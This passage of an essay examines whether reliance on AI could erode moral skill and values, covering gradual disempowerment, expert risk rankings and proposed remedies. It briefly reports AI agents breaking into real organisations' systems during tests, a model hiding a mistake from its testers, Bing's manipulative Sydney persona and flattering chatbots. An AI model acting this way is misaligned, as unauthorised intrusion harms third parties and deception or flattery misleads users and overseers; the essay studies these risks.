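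Moral life is secondary in this scenario. Manipulation, self-censorship and distrust would affect how people reason and how they treat one another. But she analyses the economy, politics and the military, and the catastrophe is the collapse of the systems that keep people alive. If people lost most of their moral skill but electricity grids and governments kept working, that would not be an existential catastrophe under her hypothesis.

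### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow catastrophe that could happen without a sudden collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, while one funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to them.

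AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't. Citizens will also have less leverage, because a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers. This could happen without any AI planning it. Eventually people could be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider that an existential catastrophe and think it would be effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the power to undo it.

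The part of their argument closest to moral life concerns culture, which they take to include beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Until now, every idea has needed human carriers, which has protected people in two ways. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. The harm an idea could do was also limited, because communities that it ruined tended to lose out to others. This protection was never complete, since many cruel customs have lasted for centuries.

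AI could weaken this protection because it can create ideas, choose among them and pass them on without human carriers. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why people would let it take over so much of culture:

1. AI can supply affection, patience and understanding, which many people can't easily get from one another. The divorced man's companion is an example.
2. Societies need time to learn how to resist a new kind of influence, as they did with spam and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call these defences cultural antibodies.
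3. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it misses more. People might eventually need AI to take part in some areas of culture at all, much as they need lawyers to deal with courts.

The ideas that spread might then be the ones that suit AI. An early and mostly harmless case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about it, so the character entered the text that companies use to train later models. Users have since found that a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

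AI could also speed up cultural change. A political movement could use it to test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that best exploit people's weaknesses, before anyone had learned to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be dangerous even if the ideas still had to appeal to humans.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although the cultures are marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues say this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but people would have much less control over where culture went. In the more extreme outcome, people can no longer follow the culture around them, or they become pawns in ideological battles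 between AI systems. An ideology hostile to humans could even survive without human followers.

Changes in culture would also affect the economy and the state. Suppose a company that sells AI companions pays for a campaign to make them respectable. If it succeeds, voters care less about regulating companions, the company earns more, and it can afford a bigger campaign. A government could protect its citizens from such influence, but it would then have more power over what they see and think, which might make them more vulnerable to the government itself.

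The paper argues from incentives and historical comparisons and does not measure whether the change it describes is happening. It proposes measurements, such as the share of popular content that humans make and the number and depth of relationships between people and AI. These would show how far AI had entered culture but not whether anyone's moral judgement had got worse.

For Kulveit and colleagues, the main harm is that people lose influence, not that moral life decays. They judge a society by how well it satisfies what people want, and explicitly leave aside whether it is ethical or just. This creates a problem when AI changes what people want, because if everyone came to want exactly what an AI-run culture offered, that culture would satisfy them perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that culture shapes preferences, and reply that one can still ask whether people's lives go well.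 That reply brings back the welfare standard and its difficulties with contented people. Co-author Nora Ammann's idea of illegitimate value change would address the problem more directly.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to treating a change in values as the catastrophe. He thinks cultures now face less of the pressure that used to weed out harmful customs, so they could drift into customs that badly damage human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues read him as saying the result could be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

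### Comparison with acute risks

Acute risks from AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, differ from slow moral change in almost every way that affects how people would respond.

| | Slow moral change | Acute disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or generations | Possibly hours or days |
| Visibility | Low, because people may see their new values as normal | High once the damage begins, though the build-up may be hidden |
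| Reversibility | Unknown, but easier while some people keep the old skills | Deaths are permanent, though survivors may rebuild |
| Measurability | No agreed measure of moral skill | Deaths, injuries and damage |
| Who is harmed | Mostly users, then people affected by their decisions | Anyone within reach, including people who never use AI |
| Evidence | Short experiments on belief, almost nothing on skill | Unauthorised actions by real AI agents, but no mass disaster |

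The evidence for acute risks grew in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

It takes conjecture to extrapolate from a break-in to a disaster that kills thousands, or from a few minutes of flattery to a population that can't judge for itself. The first extrapolation takes less conjecture because the agents did something harmful that nobody had authorised, which is what people fear on a larger scale. But no experiment has yet found even a small group of people whose moral skill declined because they used AI.

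Slow change gives people time to study it, argue about it and fix the product. If a company discovers that its chatbot flatters people, it can release a better one next year, whereas people may get no second chance after a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI. But slow change may never make everyone realize that something is wrong, as an acute disaster or even a near miss would. Parents who can't have a difficult conversation without a chatbot may not be alarmed when their children can't either.

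### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

Moral change could become an existential catastrophe in at least two ways. The first is that humanity permanently loses the ability to correct its values. Suppose people everywhere came to rely on AI for moral judgements, stopped learning to examine them, and eventually couldn't see why anyone would want to. Any serious moral mistake they were making at the time would then continue for as long as civilisation lasted. If factory farming is wrong, for instance, people would go on raising billions of animals that way. They might be happy, in which case this would be what Ord calls a "desired dystopia".

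The loss would be existential only if four conditions held. It would have to be worldwide, it would have to last indefinitely, the AI systems would have to fail to correct the moral mistakes themselves, and the mistakes would have to be bad enough to destroy most of the value of the future. The last condition is easier to believe than it may sound, because past generations were confident about practices that now seem monstrous. Permanence is the hardest to establish, since people have overturned moral beliefs that were centuries old. Gradual disempowerment would help to explain it, because people who had lost their influence might be unable to change their society even if some of them saw what was wrong.

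The second route is that worse moral judgement weakens people's response to some other danger. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a model has hidden a mistake from its testers. She has to see that this matters, risk her manager's anger and find colleagues who will back her. If she asks a chatbot whether she has done enough and it tells her she has, the warning may go no further. Something similar could happen when an institution hands tasks to machines, because machines refused to cheat far less often than people did in the die-roll experiments. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

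On this route the moral decline doesn't have to be permanent. Let p be the chance each year of a danger that could end civilisation, and f the chance that people fail to contain it. Over n years, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p × f)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and f is 10%, which are again invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe over 30 years is about 3.0%. If worse moral judgement raises f to 15%, the chance rises to about 4.4%. Even if people survived to the 31st year and then recovered all their moral skill, they would already have faced an extra risk of 1.4 percentage points.

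This route also relies on fewer contested assumptions, since people with almost any values have reason to want a good response to a pandemic. But nobody has shown that reliance on AI raises f. Good responses also depend on money, expertise and competent government, and AI might improve those. It could also improve the moral part of a response, since delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in one experiment.

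### Objections to the word "catastrophe"

Critics can say that calling this loss a catastrophe stretches the word. Most people associate "catastrophe" with death and destruction. If it also covers a world in which people are healthy and comfortable but bad at moral reasoning, it may stop conveying urgency. *Existential risk is badly named*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about the broader term. It proposes separating the risks of extinction and collapse from those of a future that stagnates or goes wrong in some other way, because extinction and collapse seem bad on many more moral theories. For example, someone who cares mainly about people alive today has an obvious reason to prevent their deaths, but less reason to worry that humanity might fall short of its potential in a thousand years.

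A defender can correctly reply that renaming a loss doesn't make it smaller, and that Bostrom's definition has included the erosion of values since 2002. This only partly answers the complaint, because people who use a technical term in public debate also rely on its ordinary meaning and can mislead an audience without saying anything false. Liu's title has this problem more than Eisikovits's, since Eisikovits immediately explains what he means by "existential".

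The probabilities are also unknown. Kasirzadeh gives none for her scenario, and notes that statistical estimates of existential risk from AI suffer from scarce and unreliable data. The many details make her scenario vivid, but each one makes it less likely that events will unfold in just that way. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, does give a number. He sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. But this is a personal estimate, and the causes of death he mentions are pollution, the exhaustion of resources and war, so it can't be used as an estimate of the risk from moral change.

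Nobody knows the probability of losing control of AI either, as defenders may point out, but that doesn't make the two risks equally likely. Researchers can at least study loss of control by watching what AI agents do when they have the chance to misbehave, but they don't yet have a test for the early stages of moral change.

The objection about recovery seems stronger than either of these. A society that has lost some moral skill but otherwise functions still has schools, courts, old books and people who disagree, so its members can notice problems and try to fix them. A mother who realises that her son can't apologise without a chatbot can take away the chatbot and make him practise. After a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, people would have to rebuild with far fewer resources. Jedlička's argument that people would resist is also a reason to doubt that the decline would continue uninterrupted.

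Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies recovered in the past because they needed their people. Workers could strike, soldiers could desert, and rulers who ignored them for long enough fell. If AI did nearly all the work and most of the policing, people who wanted their old way of life back might lack the power to restore it. This would make recovery much harder, but only if people had already lost most of their economic and political influence. While they keep that influence, a moral decline by itself is probably not existential.

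### How small losses could add up

None of these objections rules out a major societal risk, which need not be permanent or kill anyone. To compare many small harms with fewer large ones, health economists give each illness a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). They then multiply that weight by the number of people affected and the number of years the illness lasts.

Suppose, for illustration, that dependence on AI made a billion people's lives worse by a weight of 0.001, where 1 is as bad as being dead. The total loss in a single year would be a million years of healthy life. A disaster that killed 50 people, each with 40 healthy years left, would take away 2,000. That is roughly the scale at which the California law begins to apply. The total loss from dependence would be 500 times as large and would recur every year, even though each person would barely notice it.

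The calculation depends on the weight of 0.001, which nobody has measured. The weight might be ten times higher for a teenager who never learns to settle a quarrel, and it might be negative for someone whose life goes better because she gets better advice than she could have given herself. Some philosophers also reject adding up small losses across many people. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, and they could say the same about a slight loss of moral judgement. On their view, the loss would have to be serious for at least some individuals before it could be as bad as a disaster that kills people.

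## Whether it differs from other risks of AI

Premise (6) is that other AI risks do not already cover the harm to moral life. Two risks can differ in their cause, in the harm they do or in the remedy they need, and risks that differ in one of these ways may still be alike in another. Lung cancer and heart disease, for example, are separate harms that doctors treat differently, but smoking causes both and quitting helps prevent both. Listing smoking, lung cancer and heart disease as three independent dangers would count some deaths twice.

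We can test whether this risk is distinct by supposing that one of the other AI risks had been completely solved. If dependence on AI could then no longer damage moral life, the moral harm was only part of that other risk. If it still could, solving the other risk may help but isn't enough. The test doesn't show how large the remaining harm would be.

### Taking other risks away one at a time

If every AI system did what its users wanted and never pursued goals of its own, no chatbot would steer people's values for its own purposes. Flattery might disappear too, if users really want honest advice. But people could still lose their skills, as they do under Krook's well-meaning guardian, which is aligned in this sense. Someone could reply that a truly aligned AI would support its users' moral growth, sometimes by declining to answer. Solving alignment would then solve the problem, but only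 because this definition of alignment already includes supporting that growth.

Much of the best evidence for changed beliefs applies only to deliberate manipulation, because Teng and colleagues and the researchers who studied writing assistants chose which way to push people. But AI can also influence people when nobody intends it to. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022 when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Nobody had told the chatbot which side to take, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Participants read one of these answers and then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley if that is the only way to save five people. When ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice,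 70% thought it right to push him, compared with 27% when it had argued against. Advice this inconsistent would move people in different directions, though, so it would shift the views of a whole population only if it mostly favored one side.

If thousands of independent developers replaced today's few large providers, no company could use a single update to change the advice that millions of people get. But a man who asks a small local chatbot about every quarrel would get no more practice at handling quarrels himself than one who asks ChatGPT.

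If AI took nobody's job, people would keep the moral practice they get at work and have more reason to acquire skills. But they could still ask AI about their families and friends, and keeping their jobs might even make them more dependent. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes workplaces where using AI is a baseline expectation, and a practice called "tokenmaxxing", in which companies encourage workers to use AI as much as possible whether or not it improves their work. A manager in such a company might have a chatbot write her team's appraisals because her own boss counts how often she uses it.

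Finally, suppose AI never said anything false. The woman with the pension problem could no longer come away mistakenly believing that her brother had been plotting against her. But a chatbot could still sway her with true statements, by mentioning the money he took and leaving out the years he spent caring for their father. She might also rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect because its output is more convincing.

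### Moral skill and general reasoning

General cognitive deskilling, a decline in reasoning and judgement of all kinds, is much harder to separate from moral deskilling. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast general deskilling with narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators. They think narrow losses matter less because the skill is self-contained, the tool is highly reliable and mistakes usually do little harm. Chatbots could weaken critical reasoning, writing, judgement and emotional processing all at once, and these abilities are connected.

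Moral reasoning may be just one use of general reasoning abilities. To decide about her brother, the woman has to predict how he will react, notice when two of her beliefs conflict, and keep thinking when she would rather stop. She would need much the same abilities to choose a mortgage. Some remedies also apply to both kinds of decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement, partly because this helps experts keep their expertise. That advice is as sensible for settling a family dispute as for reading an X-ray. Žnidarič and colleagues include moral deskilling in their review of harms to cognition, though most of the work they found on it was conceptual.

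But moral skill also includes abilities that general reasoning may not exercise. A barrister who is good at finding flaws in arguments can still fail to notice that his daughter dreads coming home. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, uses the term "response-ability" for an operator's capacity to stay perceptually and morally attuned to a situation. It distinguishes this capacity from controlling the machine and from taking the blame afterwards.

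Emotion may also need its own practice. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of exercises for developing moral judgement, in which participants connected their judgements with their feelings and personal experience. The researchers see this as support for the view that emotion is part of moral reasoning. People also have to learn to answer for what they have done, such as by telling a brother face to face why they reported him, and someone can solve logic puzzles every day without ever having to do this.

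Which tasks people hand over also matters. Wood and Rebera worry that a machine might always take over the same type of task, so that people lose one narrow skill and keep the rest. For many people, that task could be having painful conversations. They also think that people who attend to their own character could lose technical skills but gain in virtue and judgement.

If schools and employers kept everyone good at general reasoning, people would probably keep more of their ability to weigh reasons and spot inconsistencies. But they could still get worse at noticing other people's distress or at explaining themselves to someone they had hurt. Nobody seems to have tracked general and moral skill in the same AI users, so it is unknown how much moral skill people would still lose.

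A dispute about moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else says so, bears on whether the harm is different in kind. It makes sense to take an umbrella because a friend says it is raining, but it seems odder to give up meat only because she says eating it is wrong. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate version of the view that something is wrong with relying on others in this way. But she argues that the main explanations, which appeal to understanding, emotion, virtue and autonomy, all fail, and she proposes another. If she is right that something is wrong, relying on AI for moral answers involves a loss that relying on it for facts does not, though philosophers still disagree about what that loss is.

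### What existing lists of risks cover

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database led by researchers at MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories. Two of these categories come close to the worry that dependence on AI could reshape moral life.

- Overreliance and unsafe use (category 5.1) covers people who trust AI too much or treat it as human, and who become emotionally or materially dependent on it. It also covers the resulting damage to their autonomy and social ties.
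- Loss of human agency and autonomy (category 5.2) covers people who hand key decisions to AI, or whose control AI reduces. They may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

These categories cover dependence and much of the loss of skill, but neither mentions moral skill by name. The short definitions of the 24 categories mention moral reasoning only as something an AI system might do badly.

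The categories leave out a change in values without any loss of control. Suppose a woman consults a chatbot now and then, checks what it tells her, makes every decision herself and could stop using it at any time. Over ten years she picks up its way of describing family disputes, and loyalty comes to matter less to her. The longer description of category 5.2 comes closest to covering her case, because it mentions AI that shapes a person's life in ways that don't fit her original aspirations. But it is mainly about people who leave their decisions to AI, which she doesn't do. Gradual disempowerment doesn't cover her case either, since it is about people losing influence.

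One could defend the omission, because a list of risks should contain only possible harms and a change in values is not always a loss. One could also file the change under 5.1. Ibrahim and colleagues in effect do this by listing shifting social norms among the long-term effects of overreliance.

The omission has practical effects because researchers use the list as a checklist. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 categories. On average, the experts gave each category, including 5.1 and 5.2, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible damage to a whole civilisation. The researchers caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.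 The experts did not rate changed values as a separate risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, then used the same categories to examine 200 large companies' public statements about AI risks. They would have had no separate category for a company's concern about its customers' values.

### Earlier media and human advisers

If AI affects moral life only as books and television did, it would be odd to call the result a risk of AI in particular. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies more than minds, because they let people use what others have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Fears about such technologies are also old. Max Weber worried that markets and bureaucracies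 would make life deadeningly uniform, though John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living. It took sustained effort for societies to temper the effects of print with editors, peer review and libel laws. *AI as Social Technology* restates this view and calls AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

Farrell and colleagues also wrote that large models were fundamentally different from agents, but companies have since started selling agents built on them. The comparison with print suits a chatbot that gives advice better than it suits an agent that negotiates with the user's brother.

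Comparisons like these are easy to make too loosely. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) separate the consequences that follow from how a technology works from those that depend on people's choices. The printing press was bound to produce identical copies, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because of what translators and local princes chose to do. In their view, language models are bound to obscure where claims come from, because a model blends its sources before it answers instead of pointing to them as an index does. Readers can challenge an encyclopedia's contributors, but a model's answer can suggest a consensus that nobody reached. A woman with five books on family duty can see their authors disagree, while one reply from a chatbot may hide the disagreement, although she could ask it for the opposing view. Qadri and colleagues accept that people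 could dispute how much of this opacity is unavoidable.

AI may also change where ideas come from. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the argument of Brinkmann and colleagues that machines now affect how cultural ideas arise, as well as how they spread and which survive. Its best example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo calculated that a human would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of making that move. No one seems to have documented a comparable case in morality.

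Other proposed differences are that AI answers people individually, gives reasons, covers every domain and comes from few providers. Individual answers distinguish it from books and broadcasts. Advertisers can target people, but an advertisement can't talk with a woman about her brother. Priests, aunts and friends have always given individual advice, so AI is new in this respect only because it can advise a billion people at any hour.

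Krügel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot influences people through the reasons it gives. They cut the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers, leaving only the advice, and told some participants that the answer came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Advice for the sacrifice | Advice against it |
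|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons given for the advice nor its source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma, and that chatbots add to the problem by making advice readily available. But participants judged only one extreme case and couldn't question the adviser. Reasons might matter more in a long conversation about a person's own brother.

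A more important difference is the range of subjects on which people consult AI. Users quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) took moral dilemmas, spiritual questions and doubts about the purpose of life to chatbots, although some questioned whether AI should shape moral or religious beliefs. A woman who consulted a doctor about her health, a friend about her marriage and a priest about her conscience had to weigh their advice herself. Erler and Müller suggest that people might consult several specialised AI advisers in the same way, but might then ask the moral adviser to help weigh the advice. A tool with this range can also deprive people of practice in many parts of life at once, whereas a calculator affects only arithmetic.

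Having few providers is not new. The BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster until 1955. The medieval Catholic Church came close to combining all four features. From 1215 it required Christians to confess at least once a year, to priests who gave individual guidance on most of life and often worked from similar manuals. So AI does not differ in kind from every earlier adviser. But people can consult AI before answering each awkward message, and few medieval Christians could have consulted a priest that often.

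### Which kind of distinctness survives

The harm that dependence on AI does to moral life shares its cause with other risks of AI. The habit of asking a chatbot first can also weaken someone's writing or leave her with false beliefs, so anyone adding up the risks has to avoid counting that habit several times. The remedies partly overlap too, because less flattery from chatbots and more independent thinking by users would reduce several risks at once.

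Premise (6) therefore holds mainly for the harm. Values can change while people keep control of their lives and reason as well as ever, and solving the other risks would not prevent that. The loss of moral skill is distinct only to the extent that perception, emotion and responsibility need practice of their own, which is plausible but untested. This makes the whole argument harder to defend, because the change in values is the most distinctive part of the harm but also the hardest to prove is a loss.

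## How much attention it should get and what could reduce it

Governments and companies that worry about AI have to divide limited money and staff between slow changes in moral life and dangers such as weapons designed with AI. The most detailed expert ranking of AI risks places the slow changes fairly low, although it was not designed to measure them.

### How experts rank it

Saeri and colleagues ranked the 24 categories of AI risk with a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The experts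 did this once assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

With no new measures, the experts on average estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. With new measures by companies and governments, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%. Overreliance and loss of human agency, the two categories closest to moral life, were then each between 5% and 10%, within about four percentage points of misalignment.

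Overreliance ranked only 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found some risks outside their own field more salient, or may have worried about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible for moral life. The scale defines harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none of them covers judgement or relationships. An expert who expected millions of people to forget how to apologise would have had no obvious place to record that. The 2030 deadline also gives more weight to fast-moving risks, since a change that takes a generation would barely have begun by then.

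The experts' comments suggest they had quite different harms in mind. On overreliance, one mentioned lawyers who had filed court documents with invented citations, while another feared an unnoticed erosion of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse. On loss of agency, one wrote about suicides linked to chatbots and another about value lock-in. The figure of 5% to 10% therefore can't be read as the probability of a moral catastrophe. All the figures may also be too high, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

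### What companies and researchers write about

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers and technical researchers overlook deskilling and addiction. They searched for keywords in the technical reports and similar documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published about their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination, harmful content and false answers came up from early on, and weapons and cyberattacks came up increasingly often. Effects on users' thinking and mental health came up much less.

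One search covered the titles and abstracts of four years of papers from the leading AI conferences. In 2025 there were about 18,000 papers, and more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only 10 concerned threats to thinking or mental health. Across all four years, the search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction.

They offer five explanations, which they admit rest heavily on their own perception of the field:

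1. Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
2. Companies fix faults that put customers off, such as insults and false answers.
3. A slur is visible in a single reply, while a loss of skill shows up only over many conversations.
4. Academics and companies both prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
5. Industry has the money, the computers and much of the talent, so academics tend to follow its agenda.

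The list leaves out a sixth explanation, that researchers think the other harms are worse. The Delphi results suggest that many do. The third explanation also partly justifies the present priorities, because it makes sense to work first on harms that people can detect.

Keyword counts are a rough measure of attention. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", which could easily miss a paper about "independent judgement" or "critical thinking". Sycophancy was not a search term. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked by hand how the companies used the keywords, but there were too many conference papers to check the same way. They also left out most psychology and education journals, where researchers are more likely to study what happens to users, and their count ended before the experiments of 2026. The shortage of research is probably real, but smaller than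 10 papers in 18,000 suggests.

Large companies outside the AI industry say little about these risks either, though they may not be neglecting slow harms in particular. In their study of public statements, Saeri and colleagues found that 6 of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged overreliance and 4 acknowledged loss of human agency, compared with 41 that acknowledged discrimination. But only 4 acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2 acknowledged misalignment. The sample did not include OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed. Companies can also work on a risk without publishing anything about it.

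### Should acute risks come first?

The case for putting acute risks first is that they could kill people, they are more urgent because models improve within months, and the evidence for them is clearer. If a foundation has to choose between a team that tests whether models can escape control and one that studies whether people still apologise well, it will find it easier to tell whether the first team has found something.

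Those who want attention now can accept all of this and still object to waiting. They argue first that habits form early. A child who was 10 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will turn 18 around 2030. If researchers wait until then to find out whether chatbots interfere with learning to settle quarrels, that child will already have grown up with them. Among adults, good results can hide a failure to learn. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues, which Chalkidis and Søgaard describe, almost 1,000 consultants did data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI performed better but were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills and more confident in what AI could do.

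The second argument is that researchers can't show that moral skill has fallen unless they know what it was before. Many adults still don't use chatbots, so researchers could test them before they start. In ten years few such adults may be left, and they may be unusual in other ways. A good baseline study would cost little by the standards of AI research, but nobody can do one retrospectively.

The third argument is that many remedies take little effort. Developers can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, while defending a country against new pathogens takes years. But these remedies are worth adopting only if they work, and researchers have not tested how most of them affect moral judgement. The failed predictions of "digital dementia" are also a reason not to restrict a technology just because a fear about it is plausible. The three arguments therefore support research and easily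 reversible changes much better than they support bans.

The two kinds of risk do compete for legislation, safety training and public attention. A legislature may pass only one AI law in several years, and a company's safety staff can train a model for only so many kinds of good behaviour at once. Eisikovits complained that talk of extinction obscured the subtler harm, and warnings about lost judgement could equally distract people from an AI system that has escaped. A remedy for one risk could also make the other worse. If careful companies' chatbots answered every request with several questions, impatient users might move to models with weaker safeguards against misuse.

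There is less competition for other resources than it seems. A year-long trial of moral judgement needs psychologists and teachers, few of whom would otherwise be testing models for dangerous capabilities. Some measures serve both purposes. Reducing sycophancy helps a woman who wants an honest opinion about her brother, and it may also help safety testers, who need answers that aren't skewed towards what they hope to hear. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could look for attempted break-ins and also count how often users ask for moral verdicts. An organisation that keeps staff who are used to making and defending hard decisions also has more people who might stop a dangerous project.

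On present evidence, it seems reasonable to keep most funding on acute risks, while also funding a few long studies of moral dependence on AI and making changes that are easy to reverse. If one of those studies found that a year of AI advice made people worse at judging new moral cases on their own, dependence should get a larger share of the funding.

### Questions before answers

Philosophers have proposed AI advisers that question their users as Socrates did. Chalkidis and Søgaard want ordinary chatbots to do some of this, which they call "critical AI feedback". They told one model, DeepSeek V3.2, to protect the user's thinking skills and to ask questions instead of giving long answers. When they asked for a recipe without this instruction, the model gave a complete one. With it, the model first asked questions that made the user think about the request and perhaps look in the fridge.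 They describe their three examples as toy examples, and they did not test the idea on users.

The best evidence for it comes from the experiments with fractions and school mathematics, in which hints seemed to do less harm than answers. Whether it would help with moral decisions depends on the questions. Asking "How much money did your brother take?" gets information for the chatbot to use, while asking "What would you say to him if he asked why you reported him?" makes the woman do some of the thinking. Companies could train models to ask the second kind of question by rewarding replies that make users think, as well as replies that help them. They would have to decide how much help to give up in exchange for more thought. They would also need a way to tell whether users had thought about a question, because otherwise the model might learn to ask questions that only seem profound.

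OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in August 2025. It announced that if someone asked whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the person think it through instead of giving an answer. That is a sensible default, but it would be a poor response to someone who has thought about the decision for a year and wants another opinion, or who needs to know tonight whether she is in danger.

### Prompts to stop

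Chalkidis and Søgaard also want chatbots to encourage users to disengage. A soft measure would suggest a break to users who seem to rely on the chatbot too much. They expect users who are already addicted to ignore it, as addicted smokers and gamblers ignore warnings on cigarettes and betting sites. A hard measure would cut the user off for a few hours. They note that companies already do this to users on free plans, but to save money.

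Time is a poor measure of moral dependence, though. The woman with the pension problem could hand over a decision about her brother in four minutes, while a student might spend three hours practising Spanish and learn a great deal. Time may be a better guide to emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues, whose study Chalkidis and Søgaard cite, followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who used it more were lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. A cut-off could also harm the divorced man if it came while he was in despair at two in the morning. And a system that detects problematic use would have to monitor what people say across many conversations, which they might dislike more than the dependence.

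### Less flattery

Limits on sycophancy look more promising, partly because testers can measure it in individual replies. They can describe the same quarrel to a model from each side and see whether it agrees with whoever is asking. Companies can also correct it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company attributed the problem partly to how it had used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

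A less flattering chatbot should mention the other person's side more often, which might help users notice it. But if developers overcorrect, the chatbot may be so critical that people apologise when they have done nothing wrong. An honest adviser can also replace a user's judgement as completely as a flattering one can. Theodore, who always does what his adviser says, would get better advice but no more practice at judging for himself.

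### More than one adviser

Variety among AIs can reduce homogenisation, but how much depends on how people use them. In the small model of disagreement, everyone moves 5% of the way towards an AI's rating each time they consult it. Suppose there are two AIs, with ratings of 40 and 80, and no new disagreement arises. If half the people always use the first and the other half always use the second, the standard deviation of people's ratings ends up at 20, the same as at the start. But the population has split into two camps, with everyone in each camp agreeing.

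If everyone instead picks one of the two at random each time, all their ratings drift towards 60, with a standard deviation of only

0.05 × 20 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2.

So having several advisers doesn't by itself keep people different. People who consult advisers who disagree do at least learn that the question is disputed, which may matter more for their ability to revise their values. A single chatbot could do the same by giving the best case for each side. That would be cheaper than creating new companies, and researchers could test whether users remember the losing side a week later.

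None of this helps if rival models give similar advice, or if people pick whichever one agrees with them.

### Schools and public information

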